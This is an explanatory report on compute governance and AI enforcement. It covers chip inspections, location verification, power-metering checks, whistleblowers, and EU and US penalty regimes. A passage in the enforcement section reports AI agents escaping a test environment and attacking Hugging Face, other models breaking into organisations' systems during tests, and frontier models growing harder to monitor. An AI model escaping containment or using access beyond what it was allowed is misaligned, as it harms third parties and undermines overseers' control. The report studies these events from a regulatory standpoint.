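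Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose an operator declares 8,000 Nvidia H100s but has sold 758 of them, just enough to exceed the capacity limit in the November 2026 rule. The chance that a random sample of 30 serial numbers includes at least one missing chip is:

1 − (7,242 ÷ 8,000)^30 ≈ 95%

Avellar and Grunewald also propose checking random samples of chips without visiting the data centre. BIS would name a few chips by serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine in every 2,000 a year, in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips), so the extra work should be modest. But nobody has tried this for export controls, and BIS would first need a registry to draw the sample from. Embassies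 would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip.

A video inspection is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video. An auditor can reduce this risk by making unexpected requests, for example that staff open a particular rack or hold up a code.

All these checks start from a site the authority already knows about, so they can miss undeclared ones. In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of declared facilities in Iraq failed to reveal a secret nuclear weapons programme.

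### Location checks

A location check uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be. A landmark server at a known position sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with an answer that only its own secret key could produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 1,200 kilometres in four milliseconds. If the reply arrives within that time, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip that answers a Singapore landmark this quickly cannot be in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since a congested network also causes delay.

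The method does not show what the chip is computing. It needs the chipmaker to provide suitable firmware (the software built into the chip) and the operator to keep the chip connected. It also cannot follow chips in transit or in a warehouse, when smugglers may well divert them. The cost is small for a large chipmaker. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers, while Ansari, citing the same 2024 study by Brass and Aarne, gives less than $1 million over several years.

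Researchers have tested a basic version of the method on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, which seems generous given their acknowledgement that a capable opponent could manipulate the network delays or take over a landmark server. The method is more convincing as a cheap way to decide which sites to inspect.

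### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chipmakers track advanced AI chips after export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, as Bill Huizenga's office announced in *UNANIMOUS*. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

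Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package when the report appeared on 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Chipmakers should therefore expect the Act to become law.

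The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported chips or monitoring inventories. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips as possible methods in the draft. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The burden on companies will depend heavily on which method the department chooses. A written attestation adds little to what exporters already collect, while location signals would give the government evidence that does not depend on the customer's word.

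#### Objections from chipmakers

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia did not confirm his account to reporters. But Nvidia's own work on location checks makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

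Security is a more serious concern. Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips, because attackers could exploit any hidden way in. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the text "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. This overstates the clause it quotes, which says the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, but does not prohibit one. Location checks would not need a kill switch in any case. They would add some code and a key that chipmakers have to protect, which is a real but much smaller risk.

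Foreign customers may still distrust chips that report to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Ansari expects importing countries to resist remote disablement most strongly, which would let the United States switch off infrastructure on their territory. A legal limit on what chips report would help reassure these customers, but they would also have to believe that Congress will not remove it later.

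Nvidia has since changed its position on tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can confirm the identity and location of chips when BIS inspects a site. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large cluster, and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery.

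Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse location tracking, and it would be checking companies whose orders it wants to keep. Even so, a neocloud in Malaysia should now plan for tracking whether or not the Act passes, because Nvidia, its main supplier, demands it.

### Power monitoring

The utility already meters a data centre's electricity, so a regulator with the right powers can get the data without relying on the operator. But the meter measures the whole building, so it cannot show whose chips are running or whether they are training a model. Small training runs also barely change the reading. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, which is an average of only 150 kilowatts.

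Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that it is "virtually impossible" to tell how many accelerators a site has from its power use alone. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, but neither always draws its rated power, and processors, memory, networking and cooling add a lot to a site's consumption. An authority can avoid some of this difficulty by starting from the number of chips an operator has declared and checking whether the meter reading is plausible for that number.

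#### A worked check of 8,000 chips

A site's expected power draw is:

P = S × W × u × k

S is the number of servers and W is the rated power of each, including its share of networking and storage. The load, u, is the share of rated power that the equipment draws on average. The overhead, k, is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling uses most of the remaining power.

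Suppose an operator declares 8,000 H100s in 1,000 servers of eight chips each. The figures that Sastry and colleagues give for a 20,000-chip site imply about 10 kilowatts per server, to which this example adds 1 kilowatt for networking and storage. With an assumed load of 75% and an overhead of 1.35 for a hot climate, the estimate is:

1,000 × 11 kW × 0.75 × 1.35 ≈ 11.1 MW

The load might reasonably be anywhere from 60% to 90%, and the overhead from 1.2 to 1.5. These ranges give a draw of 7.9 to 14.9 megawatts, roughly 30% either side of the estimate, so a meter reading of 9 megawatts would be no reason for suspicion.

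If the meter averaged 5 megawatts over three months, that would be enough for only about 630 servers, even on the lowest assumptions about power use. Almost 3,000 of the declared chips would have to be idle, still in boxes or somewhere else. The regulator should first ask for installation dates and usage logs, because new chips can wait months for a finished hall. If these do not explain the shortfall, a gap of more than about a third that lasts three months would justify an inspection. So would a surplus of the same size, since it could mean undeclared servers.

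An operator can make the check more precise by metering its computing equipment separately from its cooling. This removes the overhead from the calculation and reduces the uncertainty to about 20%. But 758 missing chips would reduce this site's power draw by only about 1 megawatt, or less than 10%, which is too little for the check to detect. Checking a random sample of serial numbers would probably reveal that chips were missing.

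### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the disclosure plan on 12 November 2026. He wants to know about GPU imports and electricity use, who operates each site, and which large cloud companies use it. At the time, 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

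Operators have no new duty yet. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to present a bill to parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. The proposed disclosure requirement would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. Malaysia already regulates the export and transit of these chips through its Strategic Trade Act and further requirements introduced in July 2025.

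The Malaysian government currently has little to check. Johari told parliament on 1 December that "We do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. American officials have export filings that name the recipients, but do not publish them. Malaysian officials have access to the sites and the customs records, so each government has information that the other needs. Malaysia plans to examine customs declarations and shipping manifests in its investigation of alleged re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, but forged paperwork could mislead that investigation too.

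The law's value will depend on details that Johari has not given. Tom's Hardware notes that he did not say whether operators must report models and serial numbers, or whether officials will visit sites. The publication also assumes that operators would report the rated power of their equipment. That figure would be of little use, because an operator could report the same rating after shipping its chips abroad. Metered consumption would be much better evidence.

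Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use. An operator that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for all 100. Johari's main aim may be to free up power for other users, but the charge would also make it more expensive to keep an empty hall as cover for smuggling.

Many operators will have trouble reporting on customers because they have promised them confidentiality in their contracts. Companies that rent out only floor space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Operators that amend their contracts to comply with the US rule could allow for Malaysian reporting at the same time.

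### Satellite images

Satellite images can reveal an undeclared site without the operator's cooperation. They show buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show waste heat. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images in its public database of the largest AI data centres, so the method is already practical outside government.

The visible equipment also gives a rough upper limit on computing capacity. Using the server figures from the worked check and an overhead of 1.2, a 100-megawatt site could run at most about 60,000 H100s at full power. At 40% utilisation, these chips would take about seven weeks to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. If the site's owner had reported no large model, a regulator would have good reason to ask what the building was for. Images are much less useful for a few racks in a shared building, because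 the building looks the same from above whoever rents them.

### Logs kept on the chip

Power readings and site visits, like billing records, cannot show how much of a cluster's work went into one model. A secure log on the chip could help. In one proposal that Ansari reviews, firmware would regularly save a copy of the model's weights during training and store a cryptographic fingerprint of that copy. An inspector could later compare the fingerprints from a sample of chips with the developer's account of the run.

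Other designs count operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware may be able to alter them. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure would be harder to tamper with. However, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would have to pass through it, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down. A third design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. They take up less than 1% of its area, but each one is exposed to physical attack.

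Chipmakers would have to build these features, and owners would have to accept them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and then another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. A developer planning a model for 2027 does not need to prepare for on-chip metering. Auditors can already examine training logs and saved copies of models.

### Whistleblowers

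Employees may know things that meters don't record, such as why a company moved its servers or whether it left a training run out of a report. Their tips require no new hardware and can lead an inspector to the right room, but a tip may be mistaken or malicious, so the authority still has to confirm it.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports the Senate has passed, would create a similar programme at BIS for export violations, but it would not cover unreported training by an American developer. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting certain employees of frontier developers who report serious risks or violations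 of the law, though it offers them no reward.

The more people a company needs to carry out a violation, the more likely one of them is to report it. A country's rewards and protections for whistleblowers have much less influence on people working on a secret project for a foreign government.

### Training spread over many sites

Rahman concludes that developers could exceed existing compute thresholds by training across many small sites, so an authority cannot rely only on finding large clusters. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI development, and recommends several countermeasures:

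- a chip registry combined with location checks
- rewards and protection for whistleblowers
- inspections at short notice
- registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed

Rahman rates the registry and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but less so against states, and rates inspections and the memory rule as medium against both. Inspectors should visit suspected sites at the same time, since a project may survive losing one site. Financial investigators could also help, because anyone running a large project would have to buy a lot of hardware and pay many people.

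Rahman rejects limits on internet speed, which would burden ordinary users, and doubts that monitoring internet traffic would work. The recommended registry would be least complete at first, because many chips are already in use and some cannot run the firmware that location checks need. Until owners replace those chips, investigators would depend more on purchase records and on people willing to talk.

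## Enforcement: what inspections, penalties and inaction tell firms

By early December 2026, the European Commission had used its new powers over AI model providers to ask questions but had not fined anyone. US authorities had collected large penalties for export control breaches, but apparently none from a company that only rented out computing power. Developers and cloud providers watch such cases because the maximum fine in a statute does not show how likely they are to pay it.

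### The deterrence calculation

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters such a company if

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the company has to pay, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from the breach.

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million under the EU AI Act. Suppose it could gain €100 million by skipping safety tests and releasing a model a few weeks early. The maximum fine would deter it only if the probability of being fined were above 100 ÷ 600, or about 17%.

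That probability depends on discovery and proof. If the AI Office has a 40% chance of learning about the breach, and then a 40% chance of proving it and imposing the full fine, p is 16% and the breach is barely profitable. Inspections and whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, while more investigators and lawyers raise the chance of a successful case.

The full fine is also the worst case for the developer. The table shows how the necessary probability changes with a delay or a smaller fine.

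| Fine | Value to the developer today | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| €600 million, paid at once | €600 million | 17% |
| €600 million, paid after four years | €410 million, discounted at 10% a year | 24% |
| €150 million, paid at once | €150 million | 67% |
| Less than €100 million | Less than €100 million | No probability is high enough |

In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq notes, which is a stronger threat than the fine. If the developer earns €2 billion a year in profit from EU customers, losing them for six months would cost it €1 billion. Even a 5% chance of a six-month restriction adds €50 million to the expected cost of the breach, so about an 8% chance of the full fine would then be enough to deter the company. The loss would be larger if customers who moved to a rival during those six months didn't come back.

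#### Certainty and severity

A 10% chance of a €600 million fine counts the same in the formula as a 60% chance of a €100 million fine, but people do not seem to respond to them equally. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that evidence concerns individuals, who may not think about a distant sentence. A large company has lawyers to consider distant penalties, but its managers may still give less weight to a fine that arrives after they have left.

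In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine on an American pulp or paper mill cut water-pollution violations across the state's mills by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the reduction came from mills other than the one fined, whose managers had learned that the regulator was willing to fine. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

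AI developers may react less strongly than mills did. Mills measured their discharges against numerical limits, so their managers could tell whether they were likely to be penalized next. A developer that reads about a fine for poor risk assessment may not know whether its own assessment is good enough. A first fine under the AI Act would therefore deter more if the Commission explained in detail what the provider had done wrong.

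#### Escalating from persuasion to sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should usually start with persuasion, move to warnings and penalties if a company refuses to cooperate, and ease off once it complies. They draw this as a pyramid, with mild, frequently used measures at the bottom and the loss of a licence at the top. Punishing a company that is willing to comply can turn it into an opponent, but a regulator that only ever persuades gives unwilling companies room to stall. The regulator needs a severe sanction in reserve so that companies have a reason to cooperate while the measures are still mild.

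The approach works best when the regulator deals with a company often enough to tell whether it is cooperating. That is plausible for the AI Office and a few frontier developers, but less so for BIS and thousands of exporters and resellers. Escalation can also be too slow when a model poses an immediate danger, so the regulator needs a way to skip steps.

### The EU's powers and the people who use them

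The Commission's options resemble this pyramid, although it does not have to use them in a fixed order:

- informal contact with the provider
- a request for information
- an evaluation of the model, by the Commission or by independent experts
- a structured dialogue, which can end in binding commitments
- an order to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- formal proceedings that can end in a fine

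Before August 2026, the European Commission could not require developers to give it access to a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an agreement.

The European Commission can now demand access to a model by decision. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, evaluators can ask for source code, model weights and access to the servers hosting the model. They can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it, and can have at least as much access as the provider's own staff. If necessary, the Commission can tell the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which could make it hard for the provider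 to prepare its model for particular test questions.

The same act lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, for example to keep a model off the market, if it has prima facie evidence of a breach. In the slower ordinary procedure, a provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can apply to see the file.

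The Commission generally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. If the breach is continuing, the five years begin when it ends. Each request for information restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A provider that hears nothing for a year after a breach therefore has little reason to assume that the Commission has dropped the matter.

#### A small team

Staffing will probably limit the Commission more than its legal powers will. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official counted 145 staff in the whole office, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance (cited in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The 36 and the 38 are probably the same team counted at different times.

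The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, but Soares reports that they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing the Associated Press, instead describes them as already added.

If a thorough evaluation takes six people three months, a unit of 36 doing nothing else could complete 24 a year. That would cover the main model of every leading developer, but not every new version of every model above 10^25 FLOP. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If it does, those companies are much more likely to face scrutiny than a smaller provider whose model only just passes the threshold.

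The office can also get information without using its own investigators. It has opened a complaint tool, a confidential whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other providers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These companies may be especially useful sources because they notice when a provider withholds technical documentation they need.

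### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, probably on 24 August 2026. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date.

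Accounts also differ on what happens if a provider does not reply. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, while Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission would send a further request before fining a company for silence. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer without that step. A provider might gain a few weeks by not replying, but it would also attract the office's attention.

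The Commission's requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the training data summaries they have to publish. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients.

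Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent every provider a request because it had been in close dialogue with some of them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not responded to informal enquiries. Cooperation therefore seems to have spared some companies a formal request, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend.

Mätzler infers that the office expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, although the reported questions do not include a request for a compute figure. Both checks start with compute, so a provider that cannot produce its compute estimate would struggle to show that it had made them.

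### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Financial Express, Commission officials told Reuters that both companies had informed them before disclosing the incidents publicly.

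Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had sent formal requests after judging the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that more specific questions had followed on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

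Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies' reports did not give a full picture, partly because developers do not always know what their own agents have done. The chance of discovery, which affects how well penalties deter firms, therefore depends heavily on the companies themselves and on journalists. A developer that monitors its agents poorly may also have fewer incidents to report than one that monitors them well.

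The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A request for information comes before an investigation, though some headlines had called the October requests an investigation.

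Formal proceedings would be slow to produce a fine. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces. The Commission opened its first proceedings under that law, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. At that pace, a fine in the AI cases would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would be several generations old.

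### US penalties for export violations

American export law has a longer record and harsher penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose a civil penalty of roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's right to export or receive US goods.

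Tying the penalty to the value of the transaction makes it large compared with the profit. Suppose a distributor illegally sells $100 million of chips at a profit of $10 million. The maximum civil penalty is $200 million, so a 5% chance of paying it offsets the profit. If a buyer pays enough to raise the profit to $50 million, the chance would have to be 25% to offset it. A shell company set up for a single deal can leave the fine unpaid, so prison sentences for the people behind it matter.

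The Justice Department and BIS announced these cases in 2025 and early 2026:

| Case | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems, July 2025 | Sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | Agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in combined penalties |
| Hao Global, December 2025 | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner |
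| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Sent chipmaking equipment to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC through South Korea without licences | $252 million settlement with BIS |
| Three men affiliated with Super Micro, March 2026 | Allegedly conspired to send AI servers to China through a company in South-east Asia | Criminal charges; prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself |

The Applied Materials settlement was about twice the value of the shipments, the most BIS could impose. Cadence paid about three times the value of the sales at issue. A large company that BIS catches can therefore expect to lose far more than it earned from the sales, even if it settles.

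Only the Hao Global and Super Micro cases involve AI accelerators, and both concern physical shipments. No American authority appears to have penalised a data centre operator for renting chips to a Chinese company. Operators therefore have no precedent for how BIS would value such a transaction. BIS might use the price of the servers, which would lead to a far larger penalty than using a few months' rent.

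#### How likely smugglers are to be caught

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the chips in the Hao Global case were worth about $30,000 each, the case involved around 5,300 chips, or 4% of that median. This percentage is only a rough guide, because the periods overlap only partly and the estimate is very uncertain. The alleged Super Micro scheme was much larger, and a few cases of that size would raise the percentage considerably.

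Grunewald and Fist also noted that BIS had a single export control officer for South-east Asia and Australia. That officer could visit only a small share of the region's data centres, and four of the five countries in the November 2026 rule are in that region. The extra money the administration has requested would help, but BIS needs time to recruit and train investigators. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), published by the little-known Bureaucracy Times, points out that the November rule does not establish how much diversion new licences would prevent compared with better enforcement of existing controls.

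For now, an operator's suppliers and banks may be more likely than a federal agent to notice a problem, because they see orders and payments as they happen and could be liable themselves.

#### BIS's call for self-disclosure

An agency with few investigators can save effort by persuading companies to report themselves. In its explanation of the November rule, BIS advised companies that had violated the 2023 controls, under its disputed reading of them, to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Holland & Knight advises companies throughout the supply chain to prepare for possible enforcement inquiries.

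BIS's penalty guidelines roughly halve the starting figure for a company that comes forward, and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation counts against it. In the simplest case, where disclosure leads to a certain penalty of half the size, disclosing pays if the company thinks BIS has more than a 50% chance of finding out anyway. But BIS has historically closed most disclosures with a warning or no action. If it penalised only one discloser in five, reporting would pay above a discovery risk of about 10%:

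0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

These calculations assume that a violation occurred. If a supplier's past shipments violated the rule only under the disputed reading, disclosing them would give BIS evidence for a claim that a court might reject. The supplier has the most reason to disclose if a Chinese customer arranged the purchase, because other parties to the deal may report it first.

### State laws and the Federal Trade Commission

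California has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026, but no developer appears to have been penalized under it. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's published framework called for. OpenAI denied this. The group could make the accusation only because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

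Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that several US states were also investigating AI incidents, according to ECO, but she did not name the states or the laws involved. New York cannot yet bring a case under its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies. The FTC does not enforce any compute threshold. Its main consumer-protection power is to act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a developer's public safety promises could matter more to it than the size of a training run. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on such practices, but it can impose an order that lasts up to 20 years and seek penalties each time the company breaks it. Most of a developer's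 voluntary commitments carry no such penalties.

### How companies have responded

The clearest effect of enforcement so far came after the US government's letter of June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer and named the directive as its reason.

In Europe, Virkkunen confirmed that companies had answered the formal requests from August, and OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the later ones within weeks. To answer, providers had to collect and check information, which probably exposed gaps in their records. It is not yet clear whether the questions made any model safer, or how many of the 30 or more companies have since published a training-data summary.

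OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before going public, though their reasons are harder to explain. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine them, which may have played a part. But they might well have come forward anyway, because both had already promised under the Code of Practice to report serious incidents, and Hugging Face and the other victims could have revealed the attacks themselves.

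Nvidia's new requirement that foreign cloud companies use its tracking software also has several possible causes. It came 11 days after the new export rule took effect, while Congress was preparing to make tracking compulsory and after prosecutors had described fake servers in the Super Micro case. Each of these developments probably made the decision easier. Nvidia also had a commercial reason, since the rule makes it harder to sell to data centres that cannot account for their chips.

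Evidence on contracts is weaker still. Law firms have advised data centre operators to add clauses on who owns a customer and how it uses the computing power, but we can't tell from this advice whether operators added them. Most cloud contracts are private, and the clauses' effects may become visible only when an operator turns away a customer or a dispute reaches court.

### Enforcing too little and punishing too soon

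If an authority never uses its powers, companies that comply pay for tests, auditors and delays that their rivals avoid. Managers who insisted on compliance lose arguments inside the company the next time a rule appears. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned before enforcing it, showed that preparing early can waste money.

Researchers and campaign groups raised this concern with the Commission before its powers began. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". By November, another open letter, which Uuk summarises, had asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Its signatories also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their compute use and test results.

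The Commission took a long time to issue fines under the Digital Services Act, so four months without one is not in itself a sign of weak enforcement. Political pressure is a better reason to doubt that the Commission will enforce the rules firmly. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under its digital competition law, and threatened the EU with serious consequences. The Commission had announced that fine despite months of criticism, so the pressure may delay AI cases or reduce fines without stopping enforcement.

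Punishing companies under unclear rules carries the opposite danger. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing, because it excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

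Both arguments are reasonable. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that arise from development as well as from use, and that duty would mean little if it began only at release. But a provider that read the testing exclusion literally had grounds to think the Act did not cover an internal experiment. Its position is weaker if the model was already on sale, and Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol.

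A company that cannot tell where the legal limit is may stay further from it than the law requires. Meta said in 2024 that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models out of the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Meta may have said this partly to pressure regulators, but European developers still lost the use of those models. BIS creates a similar problem when it applies its 50% test to rentals that began before it published the test.

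OpenAI and Anthropic are facing proceedings partly because they disclosed their incidents. Virkkunen said other companies had also had incidents. If the Commission fined the two companies mainly for the incidents they reported, others would have a reason to look less closely at their own agents. The Commission could reduce that risk by giving substantial credit for prompt and complete reports and reserving its largest fines for concealment.

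The Commission has options between a fine and doing nothing. It could order both companies to change how they isolate models during tests, publish its reading of the testing exclusion, and then fine providers that ignore that reading. It can move faster where the duty is clear, because a provider that gave false answers to an information request, or released a new model in 2026 without the required training-data summary, would find it hard to argue that it had not understood the rule.
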